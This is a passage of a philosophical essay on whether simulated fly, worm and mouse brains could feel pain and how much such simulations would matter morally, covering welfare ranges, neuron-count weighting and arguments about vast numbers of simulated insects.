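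Other signals travel down from the brain and weaken the response to injury. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviation of thermal nociception depends on heat-sensitive neurons and a TRP channel*, found a pair of neurons that send such signals, one on each side of the brain, and named them Epi. On a plate at 45 to 46°C, ordinary flies jumped after 1 to 1.6 seconds on average, but flies with permanently overactive Epi neurons took about 7 seconds. Epi neurons detect heat themselves and release a neuropeptide related to one that reduces pain in mammals. After the team activated these neurons for 30 seconds, the flies took several minutes to regain full sensitivity.

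A second pathway from the brain uses a different neuropeptide, and *A descending inhibitory mechanism of nociception* reports that flies lacking this neuropeptide are hypersensitive to heat. A third pathway links sugar-sensing neurons in the brain to the nociceptors, which may help a hungry animal keep eating when something is hurting it (*Descending GABAergic pathway links brain sugar-sensing to peripheral nociceptive gating in Drosophila*). A simulation based only on wiring can include the Epi neurons but not the minutes of relief their neuropeptide brings.

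### Injuries that people don't mind

Craig Montell, who led the work on Epi neurons, said in the Neuroscience News article *Feeling the Burn?* that "pain is an interpretation." He called nociception the more accurate word for what his laboratory studies, because nobody can ask a fly how it interprets heat. People's reports show that the nervous system can detect an injury without the person feeling it, and that a person can feel an injury without minding it.

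After a complete spinal cord injury, a person's leg may still pull away from a pinprick that the person doesn't feel. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage to a part of the brain called the insula, feel the pinprick and may call it painful, but it doesn't bother them, and some laugh. Some patients given morphine say they still have the pain but no longer mind it.

For anyone who bases moral status on sentience, a simulated fly's pain matters only if the fly minds it. If the fly felt heat the way someone with pain asymbolia feels a pinprick, without minding it, the fly would be conscious, but the heat would not be bad for it.

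### Three answers and three models

There are at least three views of what turns nociception into pain. One requires only the right escape response. Another requires the animal to evaluate the injury, weigh it against its other needs and learn from it. A third requires the injury to produce a state that the whole system shares, either because a global workspace broadcasts it or because the system is integrated enough.

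The table assumes that a program can feel and applies each view to three models. The first is a reflex circuit, such as the worm's eight neurons and the motor neurons they control. The second is a whole-brain model like the one Shiu and colleagues built, with its injury signals switched on. The third, which nobody has built yet, is a model in which neuromodulators and learning work as they do in a living fly.

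| What makes pain | Reflex circuit | Current whole-brain fly model | Model with working modulation and learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right escape response | Pain, if it moves a body away | Pain only if someone connects the escape neurons to a body | Pain, if it escapes |
| Evaluation that competes with other needs and drives learning | No pain | No pain | Pain |
| A state shared by the whole system | No pain | Probably no pain | Possibly pain |

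The escape view is the easiest to apply but the least plausible, because it implies that Busbice's Lego robot was in pain whenever it reversed from a wall and that a paralysed person with a burn is not in pain. It also implies that Eon could create pain in its fly just by connecting the escape neurons to the body, without changing the simulated brain.

Deciding what counts as the right response is also difficult. When Minnick and colleagues stimulated the threat-response cluster in their virtual fly, the fly slowed by about 5 millimetres a second. When they repeated this without signals from its smell receptors, it sped up by about 3 millimetres a second. An observer could interpret slowing as freezing or speeding up as fleeing, and so take either response as a sign of fear.

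### Evaluation and learning

Jones (2025), in *Beyond Reflex*, suggests that pain probably requires a way to detect damage, send the signal to brain regions that combine information, adjust it according to experience or internal state, and change later behaviour. This is close to the evaluation view, but Jones distinguishes such "pain-like processing" from the experience of pain and says the fly research can't establish that flies have that experience.

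The same thesis describes a simulation that meets part of the list. Jones modelled the nociceptors' connections in the nerve cord with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Silencing one pair of inhibitory neurons made the network hyperexcitable. This pair makes over 60% of its synapses back onto nociceptors and other sensory neurons that probably signal something aversive. In an animal that feels pain, losing this inhibition could make an injury hurt more and for longer. But the simulated circuit doesn't weigh the injury against anything or learn from it, so on the evaluation view, removing the inhibition brings it no closer to pain.

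The whole-brain model also fails. Shiu and colleagues' version doesn't contain the abdominal nociceptors, because their axons end in the nerve cord. A modeller would have to stimulate the ascending neurons directly or use a combined model of the brain and cord. In a combined model, the signal would probably get past the first step, because Jones and colleagues found 22 ascending neurons that receive more than 20% of their input from the abdominal nociceptors, well above the roughly 2% needed in Minnick and colleagues' model. None of the 15 pathways that Minnick and colleagues tested starts at a nociceptor, so their results don't show how far an injury signal would travel after that.

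Even if the activity reached the dopamine neurons that signal punishment, the standard model would behave exactly as before once the activity died down, because it can't learn. It also has no hunger, so hunger could never make it stay in the heat to get food.

The learning version of Minnick and colleagues' fly comes closer, although the modellers supply the punishment. They list a signal from the model's own dopamine neurons as a feature to add. If someone connected that signal to the nociceptors, gave the fly a need for food that could outweigh the signal, and let simulated Epi neurons dampen the signal for a few minutes, the evaluation view would imply that burning the virtual fly caused it pain.

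That conclusion may rest on a test that is too easy to pass. A short program that stored one number for damage, another for hunger and a list of places to avoid would weigh damage against hunger, learn and recover without any neurons. Defenders could ask for a richer kind of evaluation, but Brown and Birch's point about trade-offs applies here too, since animals might weigh and learn through processes they don't feel.

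Pain asymbolia seems to give the evaluation view only limited support. People with the condition have lost something that looks very much like the evaluation, but they were conscious before and after their brain damage. Their case suggests that evaluation makes a sensation bad for a being that already has sensations. It doesn't show that adding evaluation to a system with no experiences would give it any.

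### A state of the whole system

People who think pain has to be broadcast or integrated are trying to explain what makes a state felt at all. A reflex circuit has nothing to broadcast to. Integrated information theory applies to the physical chips, so its answer is the same for every model in the table that runs on an ordinary computer.

A global workspace would require an injury signal in the whole-brain model to become available to many different processes at once. Widespread activity is not enough, since people usually lose consciousness during a seizure that spreads through the whole brain, even though huge numbers of their neurons are firing. In the model, almost any stimulus sets off the stuck loop in the smell circuit, so the activity the loop causes doesn't indicate an injury.

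Minnick and colleagues' map of activity gives another reason for doubt. They stimulated each of 24 regions of the simulated nervous system by itself and recorded which others responded. Seven regions had no effect on any other, including three that belong to the central complex. Most of the output from those three is inhibitory, so it has no effect in a silent network, though it might have large effects in a living brain. In this model, an injury signal that reached these regions would probably go no further.

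Better modulation could help with this, since neuropeptides and hormones can change the state of a whole nervous system. But learning and modulation don't guarantee a workspace. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that a fly's injury signals split into partly separate routes for jumping and for later avoidance. A model could copy each route accurately without having any state that combines them, so the table lists only "possibly".

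Even then, some philosophers would require more. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that a conscious system can suffer only if it has a model of itself, negative valence, and what Metzinger calls transparency. A state is transparent if the system experiences it as simply real, not as a representation. Requiring a model of the self makes sense for dread or despair, but less obviously for a burn, which seems able to hurt someone too young or too confused to think about who is being hurt.

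The evaluation and broadcast views are largely complementary. Evaluation is meant to explain why a felt state is unpleasant, and broadcast why a state is felt at all, so pain plausibly needs both. Current whole-brain models have no working version of either. Adding learning and modulation would supply much of the evaluation, but whether the model had broadcast would remain uncertain. A modeller who added them would no longer have good reason to be confident that activating the simulated nociceptors was harmless.

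### Games that punish a fly

Hobbyists have started to stimulate simulated neurons that signal punishment. Gizmodo quotes the software engineer Alex Wormuth, who is training a simulation of the male fly's connectome to play Doom. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells called PPL101 "as reinforcement".

The choice of cells matters. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* notes that living flies need PPL101 neurons to form short-term memories of smells paired with electric shock, bitter taste or dangerous heat. In larvae, activating just one of certain types of dopamine neuron can substitute for punishment (*Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila*). Wormuth's program therefore skips the detection of injury and acts directly on the signal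 that normally marks an event as bad for the fly. On the evaluation view, intervening there is more worrying than intervening at the nociceptors.

Still, the activity of two cells is a punishment only because of its effects on the rest of the brain. If the program treats dopamine as Shiu and colleagues' model does, the cells briefly change the activity of the neurons they connect to. If a separate training program makes the lasting changes, the label "reinforcement" describes the engineer's purpose rather than anything that happens to the simulated fly. The label would be more apt if the two cells changed the same synapses as in a living fly and those changes affected what the simulated fly later approached or avoided.

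In a game where players hit, burn and shock a connectome-driven fly, the button names don't show what happens in the model, though they make the game sound much crueller than Doom. A "burn" button might activate nociceptors or the PPL101 cells, or just play an animation of a twitching fly. A "hit" button connected to the abdominal nociceptors would be closer to a burn, since in Jones and colleagues' experiments those cells responded to heat but not consistently to squashing or puncture. Finding out whether there is any reason for restraint requires checking in the code which cells each button stimulates, then seeing what those cells change and for how long.

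Players' beliefs can be a reason for restraint even if the simulated fly feels no pain. People who shoot the monsters in Doom aren't being cruel, because they don't believe that the monsters feel anything. A game advertised as containing a real fly's brain encourages players to believe that the fly can feel pain. Someone who believes this and presses "burn" for fun is willing to cause pain for entertainment, even if the brain is fake. There is no more evidence that such games make anyone crueller to real animals than there is for Webb's similar worry about connectomes in general.

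With today's models, the objection to hurting a virtual fly mostly concerns the players. It would concern the fly itself if the fly's own nociceptors drove the punishment signal and a burn changed what the fly sought and avoided long after the player had stopped. Hobbyists who would rather not rely on that distinction could train their flies by stimulating reward neurons instead.

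## How much a simulated worm, fly or mouse would count

A burn could be bad for a simulated fly and still matter far less than a burn to a person. One way to compare them is to multiply three numbers:

weight = *p* × *r* × *k*

Here *p* is the probability that the being is sentient. Its welfare range, *r*, is the gap between the best and worst its life can be at a given moment if it is sentient, relative to the same gap for a human. The factor *k* is any extra discount or bonus for the kind of being it is, and equals 1 if there is none.

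The person in the earlier examples gives a faithful emulation of a fly a 15% chance of being sentient. If she sets *r* at 0.01 and *k* at 1, the weight is 0.0015. An hour at the emulation's worst then counts as much as about five seconds at a human's worst, provided both beings' best and worst moments are equally far from neutral.

A welfare range describes an animal's capacity for welfare at a single moment. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years. Its lifetime capacity for welfare is one sixteenth that of a human who lives for 80 years. A program has no natural lifespan, so people could run it for a few milliseconds or for decades.

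### Equal or graded status

People who set *k* at 1 for every sentient being think that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, a view Rethink Priorities calls unitarianism. Birch is inclined to agree, and told 80,000 Hours that sentience gets a being into the club of those that matter and that "there's not really a VIP tier". A fly can still count for less than a person on this view. If its worst pain is a hundredth as intense as a person's, that pain counts a hundredth as much.

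Others think moral status comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals, More or Less* when discussing the idea that human interests weigh more because people have more sophisticated minds. On this view, a fly's pain would count for less than a person's even if it felt exactly as bad.

Graded status avoids some conclusions that most people reject. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if every moral patient has an equal stake in life and the stakes add up, someone should steer a runaway trolley into a human stranger to save two ants. But a unitarian can also avoid this conclusion by saying that an ant's welfare range is tiny.

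The graded view has trouble with differences between people. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, repeats Peter Singer's point that most people wouldn't dismiss the pain of children or cognitively impaired adults because they score lower on intelligence tests. The view could also rank beings more sophisticated than us above us. Putting humans just above the highest threshold would avoid this, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find that suspiciously self-serving. A defender who accepts that superior machines would outrank us might have to sacrifice major human interests to spare such machines a modest harm.

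There is also a risk of counting the same thing twice. Someone who has already given the fly a small welfare range because its mind is simple needs a separate reason to lower *k*. Doubts about whether software can feel belong in *p*, so they shouldn't lower *k* as well. If a perfect emulation of a mouse feels pain, and moral status depends on how sophisticated a mind is, the emulation has the same status as the mouse. Only someone who bases status on something else, such as being alive, has a reason to rank it lower.

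### Counting neurons

The simplest way to estimate how much an animal matters morally is to count its neurons. Shriver reports that the philosopher William MacAskill suggested this as "a very rough heuristic" in a draft of a book, and that Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears proposed it for including animals in policy analysis. None of the three thinks neurons matter in themselves.

A human has about 86 billion neurons, a mouse about 71 million, a male fly 166,700 and a worm 302. The table shows how many of each animal would count as much as one human if all of them are sentient and *k* is 1.

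| Rule | Worms | Flies | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 285 million | 516,000 | 1,200 |
| Square root of the number | 16,900 | 718 | 35 |
| Cube root of the number | 658 | 80 | 11 |

Under the square-root rule, an animal needs four times as many neurons to count twice as much. The animals stay in the same order as when neurons are simply counted, but the gaps between them shrink. A mouse counts as much as 426 flies by number of neurons, but only 21 by the square root. Nothing known about brains favours one of these rules over the others.

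Shriver doubts that neuron counts are a good guide at all. One reason is that they don't measure how much information a brain can process, which also depends on the number of connections, the speed of signals and how close together the neurons are. Large animals need extra neurons to sense and move their bodies, and elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. Counts are even harder to compare when some animals, such as the worm, rely on neurons that mostly signal without all-or-nothing spikes. In a reply to readers, Shriver adds that researchers disagree about whether neuron counts track intelligence across species.

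Greater intelligence might not make pain worse. A clever animal may have ways of coping with pain that a simpler one lacks. A larger brain might also distinguish more levels of pain without making the worst level any worse, or the extra levels might push the extremes further apart. Shriver takes this distinction from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. A larger brain would have a larger welfare range only in the second case, and Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer it.

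Studies of people don't show that more neurons mean more pain either. Some link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex, but chronic pain more often goes with a loss of volume in pain-related regions. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained a program to recognise acute pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy. The program had to use places where activity fell during pain as well as places where it rose, so the pattern of activity mattered, not just the amount.

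Supporters of neuron counts can reply that all people have roughly the same number of neurons, so comparing people reveals little about how a person differs from a fly. Shriver accepts that differences within a species are small and that any mental capacity requires some minimum number of neurons. But if the capacities are what matter, researchers could look for them directly. In its summary of the report, Rethink Priorities recommends combining neuron counts with other measures.

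### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities tried to look for the capacities directly. It assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that these experiences evolved to do certain jobs, such as helping animals learn or compare options. It then estimated welfare ranges roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers searched the literature on 11 farmed species for over 90 traits that might be related to those jobs, such as parental care or the ability to reverse what has been learned. They judged how likely each species was to have each trait.
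2. A program turned the judgements into probabilities and ran 10,000 simulations, drawing at random which traits the species had. If reviewers found no evidence either way, it treated the trait as absent.
3. The program added up the traits, giving five times the weight to those the team was most confident about, and compared the total with a human's. It assumed that humans have every trait.
4. The team repeated this with several scoring formulas, one of which cubed the totals, and combined the results.
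5. It multiplied the result by the probability that the species is sentient.

Rethink Priorities' median estimate for pigs, the only non-human mammal in the study, was 0.515. The medians were 0.071 for bees, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1.031 for pigs and from 0 to 0.196 for black soldier flies. A bee has about a million neurons, so weighting animals by neuron count would give it a weight about 6,000 times lower than Rethink Priorities' median.

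These figures already include the probability of sentience, so using one as *r* and then multiplying by *p* counts the doubt about sentience twice. In Duffy's technical account, the average figure for black soldier flies is 0.044 and their average probability of sentience is 29.4%. Dividing the first by the second gives a welfare range of very roughly 0.15 for a fly that is definitely sentient. The same calculation gives about 0.52 for a pig. One human would then count as much as about seven flies or two pigs, far fewer than under any of the neuron rules.

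Rethink Priorities published no welfare range for fruit flies, mice or *C. elegans*. The best available substitutes are its figures for black soldier flies, which belong to the same order as fruit flies, and for pigs, which are at least mammals, like mice. None of the species in the study is a good substitute for the worm.

The method's main problem is that nobody knows how a list of traits relates to the intensity of pain. The simplest scoring formula gives an animal with a tenth of the human total a tenth of a human's welfare range, but its pain could be as intense as a human's or a thousand times weaker. Scoring each trait as present or absent also ignores large differences in degree. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the results could change significantly if a sense of self mattered ten times as much as parental care.

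The team itself finds some results implausible, such as bees having a larger welfare range than salmon. It kept that result because it had no principled way to adjust the scores. To people who find the figures for insects too high, the team replies that human intuitions about insects aren't a reliable guide either. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the figures reliable. The team calls them placeholders, and the page for its later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, describes the results as tentative.

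The team's looser judgement is easier to defend. The researchers are 60% confident that the invertebrates they studied, if sentient, have welfare ranges within a factor of 100 of those of the other animals. Within that range, a fly could matter almost as much as a mouse or only a hundredth as much.

### Twenty flies or a quarter of a million

Averaging over different theories creates another problem, because the result depends on whether welfare is measured in humans or in flies. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a sentient fly's welfare range is a tenth of a human's or, going by neuron count, one 516,000th. Measured in humans, the fly is worth about 0.05 on average, so a human equals 20 flies. Measured in flies, a human is worth either 10 or 516,000, which averages about 258,000. The human now counts nearly 13,000 times as much, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

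Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about whether to swap one envelope of money for another. It arises whenever someone averages ratios without a fixed unit. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* proposes measuring animals against a hypothetical "index species", but the choice of index can affect the answer in the same way.

The best reason to use humans as the unit is that people know from experience how bad their own pain feels. They are unsure how bad a fly's pain is, so it makes sense to let that value vary between theories. This works less well if the theories also differ on how bad human pain is. Someone who thinks that every neuron adds to the total amount of experience might say that a headache contains far more suffering than we realise. But it is hard to see how a headache could be much worse for someone than it feels,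 so the human unit seems the better choice.

Using a human as the unit favours the fly, because a theory on which flies hardly matter can't lower the average very far. Duffy also tried giving the neuron count a ninth of the total weight. Even a value of zero for the fly under that model would have lowered the average by only a ninth.

### Padding a simulated brain

All these measures are hard to apply to animals, and some are useless for software. Shriver imagines a small network in which a chain of five neurons replaces one direct connection. Each neuron in the chain always makes the next one fire, so the network does what it did before, but with 62.5% more neurons. It seems absurd that the extra neurons could make the network matter 62.5% more.

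Living animals with more neurons can usually do more with them, because neurons use energy and both evolution and normal development tend to remove those that do nothing. Nothing similar removes idle neurons from a program. If only the number of neurons mattered, a hobbyist could make a simulated fly count as much as a person by adding 86 billion idle neurons. An engineer could also make the fly count for less by merging neurons that always fire together, even though it would behave as before.

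It isn't clear what counts as a neuron in a simulation. Each neuron in the whole-brain fly model has a single voltage, which in some ways makes it more like one segment of a BAAIWorm neuron than a whole one.

Other things that people might count are just as easy to change:

| What to count | How a programmer could change the count without changing what the fly does |
|---|---|
| Neurons | Add idle neurons, or merge those that always fire together |
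| Connections | Add connections with a strength of zero, or split one into ten weaker ones |
| Computing steps | Use smaller time steps or less efficient code |
| Distinct functions, such as learning or hunger | Difficult, though a short program can imitate many of them crudely |

Counts of connections are unreliable even when no one has deliberately inflated them. If moral weight were proportional to the number of synapses, a simulation of the male fly map would count three times as much as one of the female map, probably in large part because of how software detected the synapses.

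Computing steps measure the computer's work, which can have little to do with the fly. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps, even if the simulated fly does the same things. Tomasik describes a related measure, Robert Freitas's "sentience quotient", the base-ten logarithm of the ratio of a brain's processing rate in bits per second to its mass in kilograms. Moving a simulated fly to an equally fast computer ten times as heavy would lower its score by one.

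If a computer runs a fly simulation ten times faster than real time, the simulated fly goes through ten hours of activity in an hour. If it feels anything, it presumably has ten hours of experience, but each moment need not be more intense. It therefore makes more sense to measure the length of a feeling in the fly's time than in ours. Duffy made a similar adjustment for animals, based on how fast a light can flicker before an animal sees it as steady. She gave a 28% chance that this measure affects welfare.

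Redundant copies are harder to count. Suppose an engineer runs every simulated neuron on two chips in case one fails. Tomasik notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used cases like this to suggest that the amount of consciousness in a computation might depend on how reliable and independent its parts are. It seems more natural to count one fly with a backup if the second chip only repeats what the first does, but there is a better case for counting two if the chips can come to behave differently.

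The number of distinct functions is the best of the four measures, because idle neurons and inefficient code don't add to it. But functions are easy to fake. Tomasik describes a program that prints "smile" if its "mood" variable is "happy" and "cry" if it is "sad". It could pass a crude test for awareness of its own emotions. A robot could pass the mirror test, in which an animal notices a mark on its own face, if its makers trained it to detect and touch the mark. Tomasik proposes using many tests and giving more credit to systems that pass them with general methods like those in brains.

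For a simulation that copies an animal's brain, a simpler starting point is the welfare range of the living animal. One could then ask which of the animal's capacities for good and bad feelings the simulation has reproduced, and padding the simulation wouldn't change the answer.

A simulated animal might be capable of more suffering than pleasure. Rethink Priorities imagines chickens whose worst moments are nine times as far from neutral as their best. These chickens could have the same welfare range as chickens with equally strong pleasures and pains, but making them miserable would be much worse. A simulated fly with a working punishment signal and nothing to reward or soothe it would be an extreme case. If it felt anything, nearly all of its welfare range might be below zero.

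### From flies to mice

Hardly anyone doubts that living mice are sentient. Someone who gives a 50% chance that computation is enough for sentience should therefore give a perfect emulation of a mouse nearly a 50% chance of being sentient, compared with 15% for the emulated fly. If they use the rough welfare ranges for pigs (0.52) and black soldier flies (0.15) as stand-ins for the mouse and the fruit fly, the emulated mouse counts about 12 times as much as the emulated fly. It counts about 70 times as much under the square-root rule and about 1,400 times as much by number of neurons.

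A simulated mouse could arrive soon, at least in a simplified form. In spring 2026, Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* reported that Eon Systems expected to simulate a whole mouse connectome within two years. Wright calls this timeline ambitious "to put it mildly", and notes that researchers announced a map of part of the mouse's visual system in 2025 after nine years of work. That map covers about 0.2% of the brain, so a complete one would be about 500 times as large. Bradley and Saad describe another project by Google researchers and collaborators to map the mouse hippocampus, which has roughly 1% of the brain's neurons.

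Even if Eon meets its target, the result may not be an emulation. If it is built like the current fly models, it will have the same gaps, and the chance that it feels anything could be far below 50%. But a mistake would be more serious than with a fly.

European Union rules on animal research cover live vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not flies or worms. Legislators would have to extend these rules to protect any software. If they extended them to simulations of the animals already covered, the rules would protect a simulated mouse but not a simulated fly or worm. That roughly fits the ranking above, though recent evidence about how flies respond to injury and threats makes their exclusion harder to justify.

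Birch's team advised the UK government to protect crabs and octopuses, partly because it would be a double standard to protect fish and ignore other animals with similar evidence of sentience. Someone could argue that it would also be a double standard to protect a mouse and ignore an emulation that shows all the same signs. The argument is weaker for software, because the biological view gives a reason to treat the two differently even when they behave identically. But a legislator would have to be very confident in that view to give the emulation no protection.

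Birch suggests regulating brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory, in a similar way to animal research. In the UK, that includes weighing an experiment's possible harm against its likely benefits. He would like the same boards to review organoid and animal experiments together, so that they could consider whether one might replace the other. This approach would also suit simulated mice well. A board might approve a painful experiment on a simulated mouse if it spared many living mice, but refuse it if the researchers planned to do the same experiment on living mice anyway.

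Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems, and both would also be more practical for mice than for flies. Researchers know much more about how painkillers work in mammals, and they could check whether a simulated dose changed the model's brain activity the way a real dose changes a living mouse's. Leaving out the pain system would be safer in principle, but it would rule out some of the most useful medical experiments. It would also require knowing which parts of the brain make pain unpleasant, and a modeller who removed only the nociceptors could leave a mouse that still felt fear, hunger or distress.

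## What follows from running vast numbers of simulated worms and flies

A simulated fly would probably matter much less morally than a simulated mouse, but it takes far less computing power to run, so people could make many more of them. Even if each fly mattered very little, all of them together might then matter a lot.

### A million graphics cards

The builders of the webcam-driven fly timed their simulation of the male nervous system. According to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, simulating 20 milliseconds of the fly's time takes about 85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but only about 14 on an RTX 3070 Ti, a graphics card made for video games. On the card, the simulation runs at 1.46 times the speed of a real fly.

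Other hardware can also keep up with a living fly. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, fitted the same 166,700 neurons onto one low-cost programmable chip, which simulates 100 milliseconds of brain activity in 87 milliseconds on average. The chip slows down when more neurons fire, and took about 108 milliseconds when the input was a plain white image. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, found that an older, standard program needed about 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the response to sugar. People can start another run without special equipment, because the web page *A real fly brain · in your browser · no install* simulates a female fly's brain in an ordinary browser.

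A million of these graphics cards would produce 1.46 million hours of simulated fly activity every hour. How much that matters depends on the chance that flies are sentient, the chance that this carries over to the model, and the welfare range of a sentient fly. The person in the earlier examples puts these at 30%, 0.5% (her 50% for computation being enough, times her 1% for today's models) and 0.01. Her total is:

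1,460,000 × 0.3 × 0.005 × 0.01 ≈ 22

An hour with every fly in its worst possible state would therefore count about as much as an hour with 22 people in theirs. This figure is based on time as the flies experience it, and using clock time instead would reduce it to 15 people. Mogensen discusses which kind of time matters for welfare in *Welfare and felt duration*.

Other people could reasonably choose very different numbers. The table's low welfare range comes from counting neurons, and the high one comes from Rethink Priorities' figures for black soldier flies. The other values are only illustrations.

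| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that flies are sentient | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that this carries over to the model | 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Welfare range of a sentient fly | 1/516,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| A million cards count as much as | 0.00003 people | 22 people | 11,000 people |

The high total is nearly 400 million times the low one. The welfare range varies by a factor of about 77,000 and the chance that sentience carries over to a simulation by a factor of 1,000, but the chance that living flies are sentient varies only fivefold. Better evidence about whether living flies feel pain would therefore do little to narrow the range of totals.

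The middle figure of 22 people is also an average of two different outcomes. Every card runs the same model, so either all the flies feel something or none do. On the middle values, there is a 99.85% chance that the flies don't suffer at all, and a 0.15% chance that together they could suffer as much as 14,600 people at their worst.

Worms would need even less computing power than flies. If the power needed is proportional to the number of neurons, a card that runs one fly could run about 550 worms, and a million cards could run about 550 million. Using Duffy's average of 6.8% for the chance that worms are sentient, the worms would together count for more than the flies unless a worm's welfare range is less than about 1/125 of a fly's. Using her median of 0.4%, that threshold rises to about 1/7.

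### Living insects and nematodes

These numbers are tiny compared with the number of living animals. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) cites an informal estimate that Earth contains between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, with either roughly equal shares in small land arthropods (insects and their relatives), fish and nematodes, or most of them in nematodes. If nematodes have a third of the lower figure, at about 300 neurons each, there are around 10<sup>20</sup> nematodes. If small land arthropods have another third, and each has as many neurons as a fly, there are about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> of them. The true number of these arthropods is probably higher, because many have fewer neurons than a fly.

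Living arthropods would then outnumber the flies simulated on the million cards by more than 100 billion to one. Using the middle values, a living fly is also 200 times as likely to be sentient as a simulated one. Someone who worries about simulated flies because there could be so many of them has a much stronger reason to worry about living insects.

People have more control over simulations than over wild insects. They choose whether to create the simulations, and they can avoid any harm by leaving the injury and punishment neurons alone. Sebo points out that people currently know little about how to improve the lives of wild insects, which limits what anyone can be expected to do for them.

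### Small chances and huge numbers

Sebo uses insects to extend a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The problem starts with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, since everyone is almost as happy and there is nearly twice as much pleasure in total. Four million with 999,998 units each seem better again. If the steps continue, they end with an enormous population whose members have one unit each and lives barely worth living. This reasoning implies that the last population is the best, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

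Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" replaces the barely happy people in Parfit's repugnant conclusion with ants. If a huge number of ants would have more pleasure in total than a small number of humans, classical utilitarianism implies that creating the ants would be better, other things being equal. The same reasoning applies to simulated flies, and to preventing pain as well as creating pleasure.

Sebo then adds uncertainty about whether a being can feel anything. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $10 and promises to return with a fortune. You don't believe it, but the stranger keeps raising the offer. If your doubts grow more slowly than the promised sum, the expected gain eventually exceeds $10, and under standard decision theory you should pay. Sebo's version, "Pascal's bugging", concerns beings that certainly exist but almost certainly feel nothing, such as microbes. If there are enough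 of them, they can outweigh all humans in an expected-value calculation.

Sebo builds partly on Tomasik's work on wild animals. Tomasik's view that even simple programs deserve a tiny amount of concern leads to a similar conclusion without relying on a small probability. An objection to Sebo that dismisses small probabilities would therefore not apply to Tomasik's view.

Simulated flies are far from outweighing humanity on either version. To match the moral weight of eight billion people, they would need over 300 trillion graphics cards on the middle values and about 700 billion on the high values. But a million faithful emulations running at the same speed would count as much as about 2,200 people if each had a 15% chance of being sentient, so the argument will matter more if the models improve.

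### Four replies and what they cost

Some people would ignore any probability below a certain level, such as one in a thousand. This blocks Pascal's bugging, but it seems to justify ignoring ordinary risks too. The chance of a serious crash on any one car journey is well below one in a thousand, but people still wear seat belts. A defender can answer that the risk adds up over thousands of journeys. The chance that a fly model feels anything doesn't add up in this way, because running the same model again doesn't change whether it can feel.

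The threshold is therefore easier to defend for simulated flies than for seat belts. Its main drawback is that a small change in the guessed probability can make a huge difference. At 1.5 in 1,000, the million cards count as much as 22 people, and at 0.9 in 1,000 they don't count at all. The result also depends on how people group the risks. Someone who considers a hundred different fly models one at a time might ignore the chance that each one feels, although the chance that at least one of them feels could be much higher.

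Another reply is that trivial harms to many beings never add up to a serious harm to one. Most people would save a stranger's life even if it meant that a billion others got a mild headache. This reply applies to Tomasik's version, but a series like Parfit's poses a problem for it. Suppose one person is in agony. It seems worse for two people to be in very slightly less agony, and worse again for four to be in slightly less than that. If the series continues until billions have a mild headache, someone who thinks the headaches are less bad than the agony must say that at some step, doubling the number of victims while barely reducing their pain did not make things worse.

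It is also unclear whether a fly's pain would be trivial. Its worst pain is probably too faint to matter much if its welfare range is 1/516,000, but could be worse than many human injuries if the range is 0.15.

A third option is to cap the total. For example, someone could replace a total worth *w* people with

100 × *w* / (100 + *w*)

which never reaches 100. A million cards would then count as 18 people, not 22, but a billion cards would count as 99.5, not 22,000. The cost is that once the total is close to the cap, further cruelty hardly matters. If the cap covers all insects, living ones have already used it up, and it would make almost no difference whether anyone tortured another million flies, living or simulated. A separate cap for simulations avoids this, but it is hard to see why a fly's suffering should matter less because other simulated flies are suffering elsewhere.

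Sebo prefers to accept the conclusion in theory rather than give up the parts of utilitarianism that lead to it. He thinks people find the conclusion implausible partly because they are biased in favour of themselves and their species. In practice, he would limit how much anyone prioritises tiny beings, because people know little about how to help them and because humanity's survival affects how well all beings fare in the distant future. He also thinks people should respect rights and relationships, and not make major decisions by utilitarian arithmetic alone.

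If we accept the principle, then with large enough numbers, a guess about whether software can feel could override everything people know about human needs. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say people might find radically lowering humanity's priority so absurd that they would reject any principle that requires it. We can decide what to do about today's simulated flies without choosing between these replies, because a total equivalent to 22 people is large enough to justify easy precautions but far too small to justify sacrificing major human interests.

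### A thousand runs or one experience?

All these totals assume that a million simulated flies have a million separate experiences. That assumption may be wrong if the runs are identical. Ye's chip reproduced the spike counts of a software version exactly in 2,000 tests, so a thousand such chips with the same starting state and input would all go through the same steps.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in terrible pain would not be wrong, because the copy would add no pain. Bostrom also notes that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any new pain, which is very hard to believe.

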